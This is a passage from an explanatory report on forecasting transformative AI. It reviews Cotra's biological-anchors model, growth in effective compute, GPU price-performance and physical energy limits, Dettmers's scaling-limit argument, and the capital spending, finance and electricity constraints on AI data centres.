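4. **The horizon length.** This is how long the model has to run, in subjective time, before it gets useful feedback on one example.

Training compute is then a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

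Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but the results of a business decision may take years to appear, and a model that had to learn from such decisions would need years of subjective running time for each example. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. With the other inputs fixed, going from one second to one year multiplies the training compute by about 30 million. Her median estimates therefore range from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

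Cotra treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses and added three more anchors. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 years. Under the genome anchor, a model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, as if developers had to repeat the whole process. She assigned a probability to each hypothesis and combined them into one distribution.

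To get from this distribution to a date, she forecast how fast computing would become cheaper, how much developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. Epoch AI, summarizing the method, explains that it treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress. This makes it a later version of Bostrom's calculation, with a different threshold and a more detailed growth rate.

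Epoch AI lists the model's results as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. More conservative settings moved the median to 2090, and more aggressive ones to 2040. This fifty-year spread is more informative than any single date because every setting came from the same forecaster using the same method.

### How the biological anchors have held up

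In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to 2040. Much of the change came from her decision to count AI that could automate most AI research as transformative, because it would quickly lead to systems that could do everything else. In early 2026 she found that she had again been too cautious, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already felt "much too conservative".

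Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were fairly close, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200% a year, i.e. a tripling.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet practise training a transformative system. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have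 assumed a faster rate instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and efficiency has risen faster on harder tasks.

With the later figures, physical compute for training grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, for combined growth of about 10.7-fold a year. If algorithms had improved by only 30% a year, combined growth would have been 4.7-fold. Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10^31 FLOP is 100 million times the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. Growing from GPT-3's level to that estimate would take about 8 years at 10.7-fold growth and 12 years at 4.7-fold. Reaching the long-horizon estimate of 10^38 FLOP would take about 15 and 22 years. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because growth this fast may not last.

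Cotra's strange anchors distorted her forecast less than critics expected because growth was so fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the predicted date by about a year, compared with five years at Bostrom's 18-month doubling time.

Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a descendant of Cotra's, and got AGI in 2030 instead of Davidson's 2043. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models generally now have central estimates in the 2030s. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has built a transformative system yet. The retrospective can compare Cotra's inputs with data, but it can compare her date only with what people now believe. If progress slowed, her date of 2052 could still be about right.

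The retrospective discusses an objection from a blogger known as Nostalgebraist, who argued that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing becomes cheaper indefinitely, any threshold will eventually be affordable, even the computing needed to rerun evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that this is one background assumption among many, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. That reply works for someone who expects AGI within a few years, but it doesn't help with the later half of Cotra's distribution, where developers can no longer raise their budgets quickly and much of the remaining growth has to come from cheaper computing.

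The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new kind of AI might make the calculation irrelevant by suddenly reducing the compute required. A forecast based on today's methods would then give too late a date. As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten saw no such change. The closest candidate was the spread, around 2024, of models that use extra computing time to reason before they answer, but it considered this too small to explain the forecasting model's error.

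### Three sources of growth

Current forecasts usually replace Moore's law with the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They need to include spending because cheaper hardware doesn't guarantee that researchers get faster machines. Moravec, quoted by Bostrom, describes how AI researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Price-performance rose about as fast as budgets fell, so their computers stayed at roughly a million instructions per second for decades, even though Moore's law held throughout.

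Since about 2010 budgets have risen instead. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, that spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become three times as efficient:

growth in effective compute = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

They round this down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain. The figure of 1.5 comes from a trend of about six decades and is probably the most reliable. It is also the rate implied by comparing the 1997 order with Fugaku.

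Because the three factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare in doublings:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware for the price | 1.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| More spending | 2.5 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.6 | 45% |
| All three | 11.25 | 3.5 | 100% |

Better chips thus account for about a sixth of the growth. Alone, they would raise effective compute 58-fold in ten years, compared with ten-billion-fold for all three sources together at Genewein and colleagues' rounded rate. If price-performance stopped improving but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year.

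The exact share due to better chips depends mostly on the estimate of algorithmic gains. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold annual gains for modern AI models, which would reduce the chips' share to 13%. They cite Hernandez and Brown's study to support a threefold annual gain, but the study's 44-fold improvement over seven years is only about 1.7-fold a year, which would make the share 22%. Better chips are the smallest of the three factors at the two higher rates, and they contribute slightly less than algorithms even at the lowest.

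To turn growth in effective compute into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster needs a threshold, such as Cotra's 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and has to assume that ability keeps rising with compute. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. They don't think anyone can yet say which is right.

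Spending is also unlikely to keep contributing its present share of the growth. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a budget of $1 billion would reach about $9.5 trillion after ten years. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. For training, 1.5-fold growth from hardware and 3-fold growth from algorithms would combine to give 4.5-fold growth a year, and better chips would then supply 27% of it.

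## Whether processors are still improving, and what limits them

Genewein and colleagues' figure of 1.5-fold annual growth from hardware depends on chips continuing to provide more computing power per dollar. Through 2025, computing power per dollar grew at about that rate. But smaller transistors are no longer automatically faster, so chip designers have had to find other improvements, some of which they can make only once.

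### The end of Dennard scaling

Under Dennard scaling, engineers lowered a transistor's voltage in step with its size, so packing in more transistors didn't raise the heat per unit of area. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because at lower voltages, too much current leaks through transistors that should be off. Even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs a voltage change of 60 millivolts to reduce its current tenfold, however small it is, so a 1,000-fold reduction takes 180 millivolts.

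*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that practical chips built with CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current. Current chips use about 0.7 volts, so there is little room to lower the voltage further.

Once the voltage had almost stopped falling, faster clocks would have produced more heat than a chip could get rid of, so clock rates levelled off at a few gigahertz. The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, less than half the clock rate of the fastest general-purpose processors.

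Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. According to Ho and colleagues, the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives a 100-fold improvement and the later rate a 13-fold one.

### Where the gains have come from since

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the company's data-centre GPUs improved from 2007 to 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, faster than Moore's law. Prices also rose, so performance per dollar grew more slowly. The table shows the growth in performance per dollar, based on launch prices not adjusted for inflation.

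| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 31-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 31.3% | 15-fold |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 2.1-fold |

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a GPU can move to or from its main memory each second. It has improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed, so programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have gained much less from new GPUs.

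Part of the improvement in arithmetic came from parallelism. Nvidia kept adding processing units to each chip until its chips were nearly as large as manufacturing equipment can print. With the Blackwell generation of 2024, it began joining separate pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU.

Specialised circuits provided another large gain. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a first-generation Tensor Core did them all in one clock tick, while an ordinary GPU core does one multiplication per tick. AI models benefit greatly because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but many other programs don't.

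Designers also made numbers shorter. A number with half as many bits takes half as much memory, and a GPU can usually process it about twice as fast. AI models tolerate rounding errors well enough that Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Only two more halvings are possible, because each number would then be a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think further gains of this kind are implausible. They also criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, for comparing 16-bit operations on old chips with 4-bit operations on new ones. That comparison gives nearly double the growth they found.

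These gains had drawbacks that Dennard scaling did not. Nvidia's fastest GPU of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, while its 2025 successor is rated at 1,100 watts. Nvidia has also given less space on its chips to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precise simulations. The 64-bit performance of its top GPUs has fallen since its peak in 2022. Any single figure for GPU progress therefore depends heavily on the type of calculation measured.

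### Chipmakers' plans to 2029

Transistors are still shrinking, though the names of manufacturing processes exaggerate how small they are. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, about 1.6 times as many would fit in a given area. Moore's law would predict a factor of more than 100 over those fifteen years. The 1.6 estimate counts only the gains from shrinking, and chipmakers could do better by stacking transistors or rearranging their wiring.

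The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. Its next full generation is A14, which TSMC (2025) announced for production in 2028. TSMC (2026) added two variants of A14 for 2029. A13 reduces the area of a circuit by 6%, and A12 supplies power from the back of the chip. Another process, N2U, will fit 2–3% more logic into the same area than the version it improves on. These are refinements within a generation, so they would be small even if chips were still improving quickly.

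Schedules can also slip. TSMC had planned to start producing A16, the process before A14, in late 2026, but Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reports that its latest roadmap shows 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), the company has no plans to use High-NA EUV, the newest equipment for printing finer patterns, before 2030.

TSMC expects much larger changes in packaging, which connects several dies so they work as one device. Its largest packages now hold 5.5 times the area that its equipment can print in one exposure. It plans to raise that multiple to 14 in 2028, which is enough for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it plans to reach 40 with a different technique. It is also moving optical links into the package, which it says will halve the energy needed to send data and cut the delay by 90%.

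A larger package shortens the distance between processors and memory. If processors currently spend much of their time waiting for data, the same silicon can then do more useful work. The larger size alone doesn't make computing cheaper, because the customer has to pay for all the silicon inside.

### Dettmers's argument from the cost of moving data

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers is known for methods that let AI models run on lower-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers argues that GPUs have almost finished improving. (He later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text from his dictation, so the exact wording matters less than the argument.) His case has four steps:

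1. A processor has to bring data to its arithmetic units before it can use them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but do less for moving data, so memory takes up most of a modern chip.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Designers have since relied on features that they can add only once, such as Tensor Cores, faster memory and 4-bit numbers.
3. Those features are now exhausted. Better ways of connecting GPUs within a rack will help for a little longer, until 2026 or 2027.
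4. Each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more computing power. While GPUs improved exponentially, the cost of a step stayed about the same. Without those improvements it rises exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

The first step is well supported. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for modern chips, given here in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

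| Action | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy needed to use it in one operation. Making the wires smaller doesn't solve this problem, because the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, and the energy per unit of length has barely changed in the last decade or two.

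A program can fetch numbers from memory less often by using each one many times after fetching it. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns involves two million numbers and a billion multiplications, so the processor can use each number 1,000 times. This is why training suits GPUs fairly well. But when a language model writes a reply for one user, it may use each parameter only once per word. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, which lets a GPU apply the same parameters to all of them. Dettmers points out that this favors companies with many users.

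He describes the limit as physical, but the last step of his argument is about cost. If each improvement costs more than the last, scaling stops when developers can't or won't pay for the next one. His deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

His title also claims more than the hardware argument can establish. Dettmers thinks a true AGI would have to do physical work, and he doubts AGI partly because collecting data for robots is expensive. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it doesn't require a body, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly.

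### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Epoch AI has the most detailed recent data on the second step. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars.

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can perform either 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16 either way. The measure therefore mostly cancels out the gains from shorter numbers. Dettmers regards those gains as temporary, so the measure is useful for testing his claim.

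Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year over the twelve quarters, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so the average depends mostly on that one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in fitting a trend to these quarters, but not the uncertainty about when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

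Because this series begins in 2023, it can't show whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018. Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. The newer chip costs 5.5 times as much and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is again a gain of about 49% a year. However, Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, so an important part of the gain came before 2018.

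The A100, released in 2020, is a better starting point. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, provides about 2.8 times the A100's performance per dollar, and the GB300 about 3.7 times. The GB200 figure is safer. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's latest GPU is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits doesn't fully cancel the effect of lower precision. Even so, performance per dollar has more than doubled since 2020, so it did not peak around 2018.

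Dettmers's list of temporary features also fits his date poorly. Three of the six features he places after the peak (16-bit circuits, high-bandwidth memory and Tensor Cores) came before it. Nvidia added the first two in 2016, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

He is closer to the truth about the years just after 2020. In early 2023, Nvidia's H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, although it was released two years after the A100. One reason is the H100's price of about $30,000, which included Nvidia's profit margin. When a manufacturer charges more for a better chip, technical progress may hardly show up in price-performance, and if it later cuts its margin, price-performance will rise even though the chips are the same.

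Profit margins also make it hard to compare manufacturers. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU's price is what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's is what outside customers paid. This makes Google's chip look better because its price leaves out most of the markup that an outside buyer would pay.

The figures leave out servers, and they use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet. For work limited by memory, Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 7.8% annual growth in bandwidth per dollar is a better guide than 49%. Dettmers was wrong that GPUs had stopped improving, but useful speed can rise much less than peak performance, as he argued.

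### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, which runs AI models for customers, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his essay as arguing that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and running finished models for users often uses less than 10%.

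Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make training five times as fast without any new chips. That equals 2.3 doublings, or about four years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate. No real program reaches 100%, so the available gain is smaller. Reaching 40% would equal a little under two years of progress. Developers can make this improvement only once, so it could postpone the effects of a hardware slowdown but couldn't replace continued hardware progress.

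Fu also expects gains from training models with 4-bit numbers, which could make the arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit training, provided the models still learn equally well. Dettmers would call this another one-off feature. Both can be right, because a feature already in the hardware can still speed up AI for several years as developers learn to use it.

Low utilisation partly confirms Dettmers's point about moving data, because arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for it. Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much of this waiting is avoidable. Fu works on kernels, the low-level programs that control what a GPU does at each moment, and he thinks that designing software and hardware together can recover much of the lost time. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells that kind of efficiency, but the energy figures would also lead one to expect low utilisation.

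He adds that the models available in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. Dettmers had cited unimpressive gains from scaling in 2025 as a sign of a plateau, but those gains are weak evidence of what newer chips will make possible. In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the limits imposed by moving data, and Fu again stressed the unused capacity.

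### How much energy a calculation needs

Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith applied to the brain, also limits ordinary computers. The minimum heat from erasing one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which appears to leave out the factor ln 2, but their other uncertainties are much larger.)

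Current chips are far from this limit. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, or one per 0.7 picojoules. That is enough to erase about 240 million bits at the Landauer limit. If the operation takes the 0.15 picojoules in the table above, about a fifth of the 0.7 picojoules goes to arithmetic.

Most of this gap is impossible to close with present designs, because a transistor that worked at the Landauer limit would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit from two sources of heat:

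energy per operation = energy to switch the transistors + energy to charge the wires

Switching a transistor reliably takes roughly 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch during an operation, so each multiplication takes at least about 30 switches. Control circuits could raise this to 3,000.

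The energy for the wires depends on their number and length, the charge they hold per volt, and the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter, but leakage limits how far designers can lower it. They could also save energy by spacing the wires further apart, but signals would then take longer to arrive. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock.

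Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity and randomly sampled many combinations of values. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to estimate the limit for 16-bit operations, because the number of logic gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The estimated limit is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times.

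Reaching the limit would take a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would get there about 21 years after the study, in 2044. The 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's best GPUs has doubled every 1.57 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 2035, but the rate includes gains from the introduction of Tensor Cores, so it probably won't last.

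Limits on energy efficiency also limit how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If chips also became 207 times as energy-efficient, the cost of the same computation would fall about 2,300-fold. Price-performance growing 1.5-fold a year would reach that limit in about 19 years. The possible reduction is actually smaller, because chips will never be free and this calculation leaves out cooling and buildings.

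These estimates conflict with another of Dettmers's claims, that even a superintelligence couldn't improve GPUs much. He is probably right that it couldn't do so quickly, because someone would still have to develop and test the new manufacturing processes. But a possible 200-fold gain in efficiency leaves a better designer a lot to improve, and that estimate covers only the current kind of chip.

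Ho and colleagues excluded several alternatives, including analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing. Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing information. An ordinary AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate produces enough output to reconstruct its inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that reversible computations have no known minimum energy in classical physics. It also mentions a modest practical success, a 2012 processor that used 24% less energy in total by recycling some of the energy in its clock circuit. A fully reversible processor would need a very different design, and nobody has shown that it could compete on price.

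### Whether a new technology will take over

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the 1990s to reach its limit in about 2007, but he thought that new technologies could take over, as they had several times before. He was roughly right about the date. Dennard scaling ended around then, and an industry roadmap in the early 2000s had predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power. Calculations in Ho and colleagues' study show that with the leaky transistors of earlier designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts even when idle, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin of silicon that gives better control over the current. With FinFETs, the calculated waste is about 0.01 watts.

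Several of the successor technologies Bostrom listed have arrived. He hoped better optical methods would print lines as fine as 130 nanometres, and manufacturers now print much finer ones using extreme ultraviolet light. They also stack chips and connect large numbers of moderately fast processors, as he suggested. His more radical candidates, gallium arsenide and quantum transistors, have not replaced silicon in mainstream processors, and the industry has so far got past the old limits mainly by changing how it uses silicon.

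This history is good evidence that progress will not stop as soon as one technique runs out, but weaker evidence that it will continue at the same speed. FinFETs solved the leakage problem, but clock rates did not start rising again and energy efficiency never returned to its earlier doubling time. Bostrom also cited only four earlier changes of technology, all of which had worked, and nobody would use computing as an example of one technology replacing another if it had stalled at vacuum tubes.

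New technologies also take more work to develop. When Bostrom wrote, designing a new chip took about 400 engineers, a number he said had been growing. If each doubling takes more research than the one before, growth can stay exponential only if the industry keeps spending more. Demand for AI has made this easier for now. By Epoch AI's count, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. If that demand fell, chips could therefore improve more slowly.

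A chip made from a different material, or one that computes reversibly, is unlikely to affect the price of computing much before the 2030s, even if it works. The processes TSMC has announced through 2029 all use silicon. The company announced one of them, A14, three years before its planned production date, even though A14 only refines a type of transistor that TSMC already makes.

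## Whether buying more chips can replace making better ones

If chips stopped improving, AI developers could still get more computing power by buying more of them. The training compute of a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run

For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wants twice as much can wait for chips that are twice as fast, buy another 100,000 current chips, or run the same chips for 200 days. But a developer can't extend a run many times over, because competitors will release better models before it ends.

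### What more chips cost

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Suppose that a run costs $1 billion today and this growth continues. The cost of the largest run after t years is then:

cost = $1 billion × (4 / yearly improvement in price-performance)^t

| Years from now | Chips don't improve | Price-performance rises 1.5-fold a year |
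|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2 | $16 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 3 | $64 billion | $19 billion |
| 4 | $256 billion | $51 billion |
| 5 | $1,024 billion | $135 billion |

Better chips cut the bill in the fifth year by a factor of 7.6, but it still rises 135-fold over the five years. A developer who could spend at most $100 billion on one run would reach that limit after 3.3 years without better chips and after 4.7 years with them.

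The chips used in a run also cost more to buy than the run itself, because the run takes up only part of their useful life. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's review of technology companies' spending, quotes a company statement that Google generally spreads the cost of its servers over six years. A three-month run takes up one twenty-fourth of that time. If the whole $1 billion paid for the use of chips, the chips would have cost $24 billion, and a trillion-dollar run would need $24 trillion worth. The owner has to finance the chips before the run, although it can use them for other work afterwards.

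### How much of the growth came from spending

Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to separate the effect of buying more chips from that of buying better ones. Its quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
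| Performance per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Total performance sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending produced most of the growth in total computing power in 2024. In 2025 better chips contributed more, and without them the total would have grown only 1.6-fold. Most of that year's gain in performance per dollar came from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so a similar gain may not recur every year.

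Spending then accelerated again. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital (long-lasting purchases such as chips and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion over the full year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. He thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

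SpaceX may have the largest single plan. It intends to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. That is more than Amazon plans to spend worldwide in 2026, and about three times SpaceX's own investment in 2026. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion through the end of 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

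Forecasters expect the growth to continue in 2027. The table shows estimates from Morgan Stanley (reported in Zhang Yaqi's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”*), UBS (Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, 2026) and the research firm TrendForce (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Each estimate covers a different group of companies, and Morgan Stanley's also includes leased data centres.

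| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $0.98 trillion | $1.58 trillion | $1.81 trillion | 60% | 14% |
| UBS | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 40% | 7% |
| TrendForce | $0.96 trillion | Over $1.5 trillion | – | 60% | – |

Both banks expect spending growth to slow sharply in 2028. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, the $1 trillion UBS forecasts for 2026 would become more than $6 trillion in 2028, four times UBS's forecast for that year. These forecasts may be too low, since UBS has just raised its figures for 2026 and 2027, and TrendForce has raised its forecast for growth in 2027, which was previously 50%. But Morgan Stanley is one of the two lead banks selling Anthropic's shares to the public, so it has little reason to underestimate spending.

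Even if spending stayed flat, the computing power in use would grow for several years, because companies would keep adding new chips while most of the old ones still worked. A developer could also devote a larger share of its chips to one training run. The largest runs could therefore keep growing for a while after spending levelled off.

### Revenue and finance

Companies can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, AI revenue, or money from lenders and shareholders. The big technology companies have nearly exhausted the first source. By Fitzgerald's count, free cash flow (the money left after paying for operations and investments) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the four largest spenders. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative for all of them except Microsoft.

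The rating agency Moody's reached a similar result for a slightly different group, Fitzgerald's four plus Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, but Moody's expects them to invest over $800 billion in 2026 and says the total could exceed $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Moody's thinks most of the large companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at the weaker ones.

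Shareholders have become less patient too. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value on one day in October after reporting slower advertising growth. Finance could therefore start to limit the weaker companies as early as 2027. The strongest can probably continue for longer if AI brings in enough revenue to repay the debt.

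The evidence on revenue is mixed. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but still planned to spend $278 billion more than it took in over those years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). By the end of November, its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

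Anthropic has grown much faster. Its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October 2026 alone, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its revenue almost covered its operating costs in its latest reported quarter, when its operating margin was minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $452 billion falls before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic can't pay that from its present revenue, so it needs the growth to continue.

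### Electricity

Nvidia's customers could need almost 14 gigawatts of additional power in 2027, according to a rough estimate based on Morgan Stanley research described by Zhang. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The bank projects that Nvidia will receive $680 billion that year, or about 43% of AI capital spending. It also expects a coming generation of Nvidia hardware to bring in more than $50 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. The estimate assumes that the hardware sold in 2027 brings in $50 billion per gigawatt.

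The price of generating equipment is unlikely to stop companies from buying more chips. GE Vernova's gas turbines have risen in price from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt since the early 2020s, but a gigawatt of turbines still costs only $3 billion, compared with $50 billion for the chips it would power. Delivery time is a bigger problem, because GE Vernova has sold out its production until 2029. Connecting a site to the grid can also take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Moody's.

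Electricity is already limiting where and when companies can build data centers. Companies that ordered equipment early can keep growing, but one that starts planning a very large site now may not have full power there before about 2030. Some developers are installing their own generators to avoid the wait. Anthropic reportedly agreed in September to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this.

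Without better chips, electricity demand would grow much faster. Suppose a training run uses 100 megawatts today and the compute used for such runs grows fourfold a year. In five years, a run would need about 100 gigawatts if chips stayed the same, but only about 11 gigawatts if their energy efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years.

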